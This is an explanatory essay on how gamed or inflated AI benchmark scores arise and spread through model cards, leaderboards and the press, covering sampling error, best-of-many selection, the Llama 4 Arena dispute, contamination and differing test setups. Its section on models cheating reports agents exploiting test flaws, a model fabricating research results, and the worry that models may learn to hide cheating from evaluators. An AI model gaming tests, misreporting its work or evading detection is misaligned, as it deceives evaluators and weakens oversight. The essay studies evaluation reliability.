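# How a gamed AI benchmark score spreads through model cards, leaderboards, the press, procurement and policy

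## What is a benchmark score, and who passes it on?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming problems or office work with files attached, and the result is usually a single number, the score. People have acted on benchmark results for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 test of speech transcription helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. In the test, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, advanced AI did no better than plain statistical methods. Interest returned after a neural network easily beat its rivals in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

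A model's developer often measures its scores and publishes them at release. Leaderboards, newspapers, sales staff and government reports repeat the numbers, mostly without running the test again. If the first measurement was wrong, they all repeat the error, and a purchase or policy may be based on it.

### A test with 200 questions

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model gets 120 of them right. Its score is 60%.

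To produce that figure, someone had to decide how to word the prompts, which tools and software the model could use, how many attempts it got and how much computing it could spend on each answer. Together these choices make up the test setup, so a score of 60% describes both the model and the setup. The nearest term for this setup is "protocol" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators should record even which company hosted the model during the test, because the same model can produce materially different results on different hosts.

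The score also depends on luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the benchmark's author could have written. Another draw might have given the same model 57% or 63%. This variation is the sampling error. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller estimates it with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 200 questions, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 53% to 67%. If someone drew many such tests and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on the whole pool.

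That is a wide range for a score that companies often quote to one decimal place. Suppose a competitor gets 128 questions right, or 64%. If the two results are independent, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 4.8 points and a 95% interval from −5.5 to +13.5, so the competitor may well be no better. But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to miss the same ones, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the interval shrinks to roughly −2.7 to +10.7, which still includes zero.

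On small tests, the simple formula understates the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of tests and found that "95%" intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, the simple interval has zero width, which would mean perfect certainty even from 20 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend an older formula, the Wilson interval. For 120 correct answers out of 200, it gives 53.1% to 66.5%, nearly the same as the simple formula.

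The margin of error depends heavily on the number of questions. At a score of 60%, it is about 25 points either way on AIME, a mathematics competition that Bowyer and colleagues list at 15 problems, and about 4 points on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. It is under 1 point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with some 15,000 questions on subjects from physics to accounting. Even a long test can provide less information than its length suggests. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this in real results from DROP, the standard error was three times as large as the simple estimate.

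The interval should be narrower if the score is meant to describe performance only on the benchmark's own questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls this "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all questions like them. Benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty from the choice of questions, only from the model's inconsistency in answering them. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer needs the wider interval because they will use the model on questions other than those 200.

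### From the benchmark's author to the official report

The benchmark's author writes or collects the questions, fixes the answer key and often publishes code so that others can run the test. Authors vary in how carefully they check the questions. The Markup's reporters read dozens of benchmark papers and datasets for *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024). Students had gathered the MMLU questions from free sources online. Rowan Zellers, lead author of another popular test, HellaSwag, told the reporters that "we kind of just made these benchmarks up". Once the questions are public, the author has to trust others to follow the instructions and keep the questions out of their training data.

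The model's developer then runs the benchmark with a setup it chooses and can inspect every answer. This is probably the most thorough check the score will ever get, and the developer has a stake in the result. The developer seldom gives rival models the same attention, and a single table can combine numbers from several sources. Google states in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) that it computed many of the Gemini scores itself, averaging several runs on the smaller tests, and used other companies' self-reported numbers for their models unless it noted otherwise. Some figures came from public leaderboards, and Toolathlon's creators supplied the Gemini results for that benchmark.

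The developer then puts the results into a model card, its published description of the model. A typical one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), has a table of scores on eighteen benchmarks and indexes for up to five models, with no error ranges, and a link to a separate page on method. Writing the card adds no new measurement and mainly requires copying the numbers correctly. Anyone who then copies the table can easily omit the link to the method page.

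One row in that table, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, comes from further along the chain. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 56 on it, and three rivals score between 55 and 57. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score, and a composite index combines several benchmark scores into one average, using weights its maker chooses. Some leaderboard operators accept developers' results, while others, including Artificial Analysis, the firm behind this index, run the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as an average of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories. The firm promises "identical conditions" for all models, although it adopts a developer's recommended temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and gives each reasoning model its own limit on length. Running the tests itself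 lets the firm check the developer's arithmetic and setup, but it still relies on outside authors for several of the tests and their answer keys, and it cannot see what a model trained on. The scores also still carry sampling error. One component, with a weight of 10%, has only 40 problems.

Two independent parties rarely publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs they found, 98.2% had scores from only one party. That party usually seems to have been someone other than the model's developer, since developer-only reporting was most common on agentic benchmarks, where the model carries out multi-step tasks, and even there it made up only 15.1%. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measurement,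 their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Most results (96.5%) also lacked at least one basic setting that a second tester would need, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. A score published without these settings may still be correct, but it is hard to check.

Independent testing supports developers' own scores on at least one well-known test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025. It compared the results with published scores, seven from the developers and one from an outside tester whose result the developer had endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. This is good evidence against gross exaggeration but weaker evidence against small exaggeration, because with standard errors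 of 2 to 3 points, a developer could have added 3 points without the difference standing out. Epoch AI also used the same questions as the developers, so a model that had memorised them would have scored just as well in the rerun.

Even independent testers use the developer's score as a reference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare early results with developer-reported scores and to investigate substantial discrepancies, in case the model is running badly. This is sensible advice, but if the developer's score is inflated, a correct lower result will at first look like the tester's mistake.

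After this point hardly anyone measures anything. A reporter can confirm that a company published a number and ask outsiders about it, but usually takes the measurement itself on trust. When Google's chief executive announced in December 2023 that a Gemini model had "a score of 90.0%" on MMLU and was the first to outperform human experts, the quotation was easier to check than the score. The Markup's reporters went further than most by reading the questions.

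Buyers' one advantage is that they can try a model on their own work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A buyer who relies on the report alone trusts both that the measurement is accurate and that the test resembles the job. Speaking to The Markup about a model that had passed the bar exam, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

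The officials and advisers who write government reports are the last to pass a score on. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. All of the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a score, and all said policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. So the writer of an official report is likely to check where a score came from but take the setup, the answer key and the training data on trust.

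Investors are in a similar position with ESG ratings, the scores that rating firms give companies for their environmental, social and governance conduct. The firms sell these ratings to investors, many of whom act on a single number without checking it. The comparison is useful because researchers have studied what investors do when a rating is wrong, and such evidence is scarce for AI scores.

### Four faults that people run together

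A score that looks too good is sometimes the result of gaming, as critics tend to conclude, but it can also result from three other faults. The 200-question test helps to distinguish gaming from the others.

Gaming means deliberately raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a developer might test twenty versions of a model that are all about equally good and publish only the one that happened to reach 66%. This selective reporting takes advantage of ordinary sampling error. Because gaming involves intent, outsiders can seldom prove it from the score alone.

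Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers, either exact or reworded. Suppose the training data included 40 of the 200 questions and the model remembers all 40 answers. If it also solves 60% of the other 160, or 96 questions, it gets 136 right and scores 68%. This can happen by accident because developers train on huge amounts of web text, which includes copies of public tests. If the developer put the questions there deliberately, the contamination is also gaming. Google DeepMind (2026) compared the problem to seeing the exam questions in advance and conceded that such results "can only be trusted to an extent". The usual protection is a held-out test, whose questions are kept private.

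A faulty test produces wrong scores because it rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of the 200 questions, a perfect model can score only 95%, and a model that solves 60% will score about 57%. A model that scores 98% on this test deserves suspicion, since it has probably learned the key. A programming test that checks too little has the opposite fault and passes code that does not work.

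Comparing scores from different test setups can mislead even when each score is accurate. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly scores about 60% with one attempt per question and about 84% with two, if either may succeed. Comparing that 84% with a rival's single-attempt 60% would show a 24-point lead that comes entirely from the extra attempt. Published tables can lead to milder versions of this mistake. For SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, Google ran its Gemini models in an internal version of its own agent software, but by default used competitors' self-reported scores. Google's model card *Gemma 4 31B* labels an older model's column "no think", which suggests that the model answered without the reasoning step available to newer models. A reader who copies the numbers without the label can no longer tell how much of the improvement comes from the setup.

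A score is inflated if it is higher than the model would get on fresh tasks of the same kind, whatever the cause. The sampling error does not measure this inflation. If the benchmark had 20,000 questions and the same share of them, a fifth, had leaked, the model would still score about 68%, and the 95% interval would extend less than a percentage point on either side.

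## How can a score rise without the model getting better?

A published score can rise in four ways while the model's ability stays the same. The developer may test many versions and publish the best result, the training data may contain test material, the test setup may be more generous than a rival's, or the model may cheat on the test. All four can happen without any intent to mislead, but a developer could also use any of them deliberately.

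### Choosing the best of many tries

When a developer tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high because of luck. If each result is the true score plus a random error, the developer is publishing the result with the most favorable error.

This bias grows with the number of versions. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a normally distributed error is below x standard deviations (xσ). The probability that N independent errors are all below xσ is Φ(x)^N. For ten versions, this is about one half at x = 1.5, so the largest error has about an even chance of exceeding 1.5σ. On average, the largest error is 1.54σ for ten versions and 2.00σ for 27.

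Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, provides a value for σ. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into ratings, on a scale where model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were identical. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, each with a 95% interval of roughly ±21 points. Dividing 21 by 1.96 gives a σ of about 11 points.

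| Equally good versions tested | Expected error of the best one | In Arena points, if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

A visitor would hardly notice a difference of 22 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of the votes, but it matters more for rank. The two identical copies were only 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them.

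A team that uses the Arena to find its best version for release gets the same 22-point bias as a team that wants a flattering number. A team can remove the bias by testing the winning version again and publishing only the second result.

### Llama 4 and the Arena dispute

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an "experimental" version ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) reports that this was not the model Meta gave to the public. Even if the rating was accurate, it did not measure the public model. Luck cannot explain the substitution, and someone at Meta must have known that the versions differed.

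Later that month Singh and colleagues published their study of the leaderboard, based on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. They sampled votes on the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, all tested in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for images. The companies did not have to publish the results of versions they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competed with these companies and had its own models on the Arena, and they disclosed this. The team could not see the private versions' final scores, so it could show that Meta was able to select among 27 versions but not how much Meta gained.

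Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the possible gain. They report that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, but in their summary of the same section they give a gain of about 100 points for only 10 versions. The two figures can hardly both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions should bring a larger gain.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary. The objection is fair because the gain is proportional to the spread. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of about 27. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 11 points, most of the spread must come from real differences between the versions. Luck then accounts for 11²/27², or about 17%, of the gain.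 That is about 8 points out of 50, and the other 42 would come from picking a version that voters really prefer.

LMArena put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table's method gives a roughly similar figure of 14 points, which is the error after 3,000 votes (6.3 points for evenly matched models) multiplied by 2.25. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so after only 1,000 votes it is about 11 points. LMArena added that the bias disappears as new votes come in, which is correct if the same model stays on the leaderboard. For example, a bias of 22 points after 1,000 votes falls to about 7 once the average includes another 2,000 votes that played no part in choosing the model. But the bias is largest at the start, when a newly released model gets the most attention.

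The two sides also disagreed about the identical copies. LMArena said the 17-point gap between their scores was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since the gap is about one standard error of the difference. But a developer who picks the best of several results can benefit from noise alone, so the experiment still supports Singh and colleagues' main point.

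In its first reply, on social media, LMArena said its policy prevented companies from just reporting their highest score, because it published only the score of the model they released. But a company can comply by releasing whichever version scored highest, a point Willison thought the reply had missed.

Such testing does help to find better models to some extent, as LMArena said in its defence, but voters' preferences are an imperfect guide to ability. Willison noted that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release, and they ended up 38 points apart, with nine models between them. If voters only liked one version's style better, even a real and lasting lead on the Arena would not mean that it was better at anything else.

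Training on Arena data may widen this gap between the rating and general ability. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained to do well in one of the rankings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such training can raise a score than of how much it raises an Arena rating.

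One of LMArena's disagreements with the study was mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity and that the study had put them at 8.8%. The study's text gives 8.9%, and that figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Whether all providers had equal access to private testing is harder to settle. LMArena said any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, its policy had been public since March 2024, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers had known about the option. LMArena then promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy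 had not made this clear.

LMArena also announced a "provisional" label for the scores of models chosen from more than ten versions tested in parallel. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 votes after release. This rule would have covered Meta's 27 versions but not Google's 10. It also promised to mark retired models clearly, after Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had quietly stopped appearing in votes, when the official list had only 47. The announced changes did not include the study's first recommendation, that the Arena permanently publish the score of every version tested.

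In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had improved its scores by running different versions of the model on different tests. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had attributed outsiders' trouble in reproducing results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but he was a senior insider, and his account fits the substitution already visible on the Arena.

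Reporting different versions of a model on different benchmarks can produce a table of scores that no single version achieves. Suppose one version scores 70% in mathematics and 60% in programming, and another scores 60% in mathematics and 70% in programming. A table with the better result for each subject shows 70% for both. Both scores are true measurements, but a customer cannot get a model that achieves both. This takes intent, or at least a decision not to tell readers which version produced which score, whereas an honest search for the best version does not.

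### When the model has seen the test

Contamination raises a score by an amount that depends on how much of the test leaked and how much the leak helped. Let a be the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen, c the share of questions that leaked into its training data, and m its accuracy on those leaked questions. On a test with n questions, the model correctly answers (1 − c)na of the unseen ones and cnm of the leaked ones. Dividing the total by n gives

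reported score = (1 − c)a + cm.

If a model's true accuracy is 40%, but a fifth of the questions leaked into its training data and it answers 90% of those correctly, its reported score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. That is 10 points above its true accuracy, and it would outrank an uncontaminated rival whose true accuracy is 45%.

The inflation is the reported score minus a, which equals c(m − a), so the same leak raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would gain only 2 points in this example. If both models had trained on the leaked questions, the gap between their scores would shrink from 40 points to 32.

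Someone who knows only that a fifth of the questions leaked cannot calculate the true accuracy, because m is unknown, but they can find its limits. At most, the model got every leaked question right, so a reported 50% implies a true accuracy of at least (50% − 20%)/0.8, or 37.5%. If the leak did not lower the score, the true accuracy is at most 50%. These limits assume that the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest, which may be wrong if, for example, people mostly copy the easiest questions around the web.

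A developer who can identify the leaked questions can score the others separately. In a 200-question version of the example, the model would get 36 of the 40 leaked questions right (90%) but only 64 of the other 160 (40%), a difference far too large to be chance. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because they cannot search the training data. Even the developer may miss reworded questions.

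The effect can be hard to measure. In July 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released the model Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the model had an advantage on CursorBench, the company's own programming benchmark, because an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase "was accidentally included in training". It added that "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left CursorBench out of the announcement's results, removed the data for future models and said it was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

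The tasks in CursorBench come from real sessions in Cursor's software, as Epoch AI explains, and often involve changes to several files. Presumably some of those sessions were with Cursor's own engineers, working on the code that leaked. If so, the model may have seen the code around a task, or a later version with the problem already fixed, without seeing the task itself. That would make it unclear which tasks to count as leaked, and so what value c should have.

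Cursor's claim that this was an accident is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it. The company says it trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens (pieces of text a few characters long) of its own data, and one unwanted snapshot could easily get in. Cursor also volunteered the information and dropped the score, even though the disclosure hurt its launch. A developer who had leaked the code deliberately to raise the score would have had little reason to do either.

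At least some readers saw the footnote. Handy AI's newsletter, *Model Drop*, called the benchmark "conspicuously missing" and explained why. Cursor itself still listed CursorBench among the model's results on 12 July, in a caption on *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the German version of its product page. The caption may just have been out of date, but the page did not include the footnote's warning.

Cursor later added new, longer problems in CursorBench 4.0. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a score of 46.3% for Grok 4.7 on this version, between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. Both the model and the tasks had changed, so this result doesn't measure how much the leak had helped Grok 4.5.

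### More attempts, more effort, better tools

Unlike contamination, a generous test setup can produce gains that carry over to new tasks. If a model does better with five attempts on the benchmark, it will probably also do better with five attempts on similar work, and in that case its score is not inflated.

If a model solves each problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, extra attempts help much less than this because models fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. AI Productivity reproduces results from SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.3% of problems on the first try and 75.4% within five tries. If its attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, it would have solved more than 99% within five.

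The extra attempts still changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 led the table on the first try with 65.3% but reached only 70.2% with five, which tied it for sixth among the ten listed models. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from fifth to first. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. Five attempts are useful to a programmer who has an automatic check to pick out the working solution, but much less useful to someone who has to read all five.

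Software can also combine several attempts into one answer. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes a service that ran Claude Opus 4.8 twice in parallel and combined the results, scoring nearly seven points higher than a single call. The user sees one answer and may not realise that it took two runs. Similarly, the "ultra mode" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol divides work among several helper agents. R&D World reports a score of 91.9 in this mode and 88.8 for the model alone, compared with 88.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The helpers would therefore account for 3.1 of the 3.9 points that ultra mode gains over GPT-5.5.

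Developers also choose how long a model may reason before it answers, and sometimes that choice alone determines which model ranks first. Cursor compared its earlier model Composer 2.5 with two rivals on CursorBench, where Composer scored 63.2%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives two sets of scores for the rivals. At their highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%, which put Composer third. At their default settings, they scored 61.6% and 59.2%, which put Composer first. Cursor could truthfully have announced either ranking, and which comparison is fairer depends mainly on what customers will pay for, since higher settings usually cost more per task.

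Comparisons between a company's own models can have the same problem. In the Grok 4.7 announcement, Cursor set the new model to "extra high" effort for most tests and its predecessor, Grok 4.6, to "high". Grok 4.7 scored 5.9 points higher on CursorBench 4.0, but some of that gain may come from the extra effort. Cursor labelled the columns, so a careful reader can see that the settings differ.

The software around the model can also affect its score. Handy AI reports that Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% on version 1.0 of the programming benchmark DeepSWE when the provider ran it, and 53% on version 1.1 with a neutral setup. The nine-point drop may partly reflect the change in setup, but the benchmark version also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

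Someone has to choose the setup for a benchmark, and every choice favours some models. A developer may use its own software because customers will use it too, or because it tried several setups and kept the one with the best score, which is gaming. The published number looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know which other setups the developer had tried.

### Models that cheat on the test

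AI agents can also raise their scores by exploiting flaws in a test or breaking its rules. The developer may not want this or even know about it. In the worst case, the tester cannot produce a usable score.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that length here means how long a human would need for the task, not how long the model runs. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software, so the estimate depended on how it counted the cheating.

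| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Each method has a weakness. Counting the attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than a year.

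The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Frischholz, in *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a report for the German site ComputerBase, notes that 11.3 hours would put the model just behind Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. At 270 hours it would be far ahead. METR, the independent evaluator, did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

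OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The published findings were still unflattering to OpenAI. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in its own documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

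The problem affects more than one company. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently try more often. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised those results. This review takes time, and a developer or leaderboard that skips it may publish a higher score.

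*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raised the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, including one by NIST that detected it in 0.3% of its test records, so the size of the effect probably varies widely with the models, the tasks and the auditor's methods. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

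Nobody has to intend to inflate a score, arguably not even the model that cheats. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. When its researchers asked models about their actions, the models often described the actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. METR also thinks that a task's wording can affect how often models cheat. A developer that learns of the cheating and publishes the score anyway becomes responsible for the inflation, if it wasn't already.

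Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each figure is an average over repeated runs of 25 scenarios.

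These rates cannot be used to correct published benchmark scores. Gray Swan's scenarios include workplace chores, such as freeing up storage space, where no benchmark score is at stake. A model that cheats in half of the scenarios might have no opportunity to cheat on a multiple-choice exam. A model that rarely cheats could still raise its score substantially with a single successful trick on a poorly protected programming test. The rates are more useful for deciding which models' test records to inspect first.

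A low rate can also mean that a model has become better at hiding its cheating. METR raised this possibility in June, before GPT-6.2 Astra existed. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for testers to notice, and wrote that it might worry more if future models showed far less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with a more honest model, but a model that had learned to avoid detection could also produce it.

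## How does one score spread through model cards, leaderboards and indexes?

A new score usually appears first in the developer's release post and model card. Rival developers then put it in their comparison tables, websites add it to their collections, and some composite indexes factor it into their overall scores. At each step, someone can copy the number without running the test.

In the earlier example of the leaky 200-question test, everyone who copies the model's 68% score also copies the 8 points that came from leaked questions, and no one can detect those points from the score alone.

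### What developers choose to announce

A release post usually reports only some of a model's results. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 large developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, has 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, was in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most popular was in about a quarter.

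Readers therefore have few benchmarks on which to compare models from different developers. Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in release posts work more as a flexible way to tell a story of progress than as standard measurements. The counts alone don't establish that motive, because the dataset covers models that produce text, code, images, audio and video, which need different benchmarks. It also leaves out model cards, so a score missing from the post may still be in the card. The authorship of the benchmarks is better evidence for their view. Developers had helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made.

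Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who copies the label along with the score may present a programming score as evidence of general reasoning.

Developers seem to keep citing a test after its faults become known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's mentions in release posts came after that report. The test was only a few months old and still gaining users, so the criticism may have slowed its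 spread a little, but it did not stop it.

### From the model card to a rival's table

A developer can fill in the columns for rival models in a model card or technical report by running those models or copying their published scores.

Copying scores from other reports is common, at least among developers of open-weight models. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports published since 2020. Developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores in 22 reports and none in seven, while the other 11 were unclear. Developers had rerun all the rival models under one setup in only eight reports. These counts are approximate because language models coded the reports and no human has checked their work. The two models' codes for copied scores matched in 82% of the reports. The sample excluded models whose documentation links to no paper, which Türkoğlu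 considers the least documented.

Developers have good reasons to copy rivals' published scores. Running a dozen rival models is expensive, and some are not available to outsiders. A copied score at least comes from a setup that the rival chose for its own model. Rerunning the tests, as Mistral did for its Mistral 7B report, puts every model under the same conditions, but those conditions may happen to suit the new model best.

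*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because different software ran the test. If a developer's new model scored 55, it could have been presented as well ahead of LLaMA 65B or well behind it, depending on which score the developer copied.

Competitors have the strongest motive to question an inflated score, and copying it can hurt them. Suppose a competitor's model legitimately scores 64% on the 200-question test. If the competitor copies the inflated 68% into its model card, it reports that its model is 4 points behind when it is really 4 points ahead. The competitor may suspect a leak but has no way to prove one. Readers may also take the 68% more seriously because a competitor has printed it.

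### Websites that collect scores

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, runs leaderboards that collect scores from elsewhere. According to *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026), a developer puts a small results file in the model's online folder, or someone else proposes one. Hugging Face reads these files automatically and ranks the models on each benchmark without running the tests itself.

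An entry can earn a "verified" mark only if the evaluation runs on Hugging Face's own computing service with a program called Inspect, which produces a cryptographic token as proof. In October 2026 the AI developer VIDRAFT checked all 1,108 entries on 44 official leaderboards, from 102 organisations, and found that none had the mark.

No entry carried proof that it had gone through the checking system, though the scores may still be right. Most entries probably come from the models' own developers, but the data do not record who ran each test. A link to an outside page does not prove that an outsider ran the test. Sixteen of the 44 leaders had no note on how the score was measured.

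VIDRAFT has an interest in the audit's results because its FINAL-Bench entries led 11 of the 44 leaderboards. One result makes VIDRAFT look better than the others, since all 11 of its leading entries had notes, compared with 17 of the other 33. But the main finding applies to VIDRAFT's entries too, and anyone can check it through Hugging Face's public data interface.

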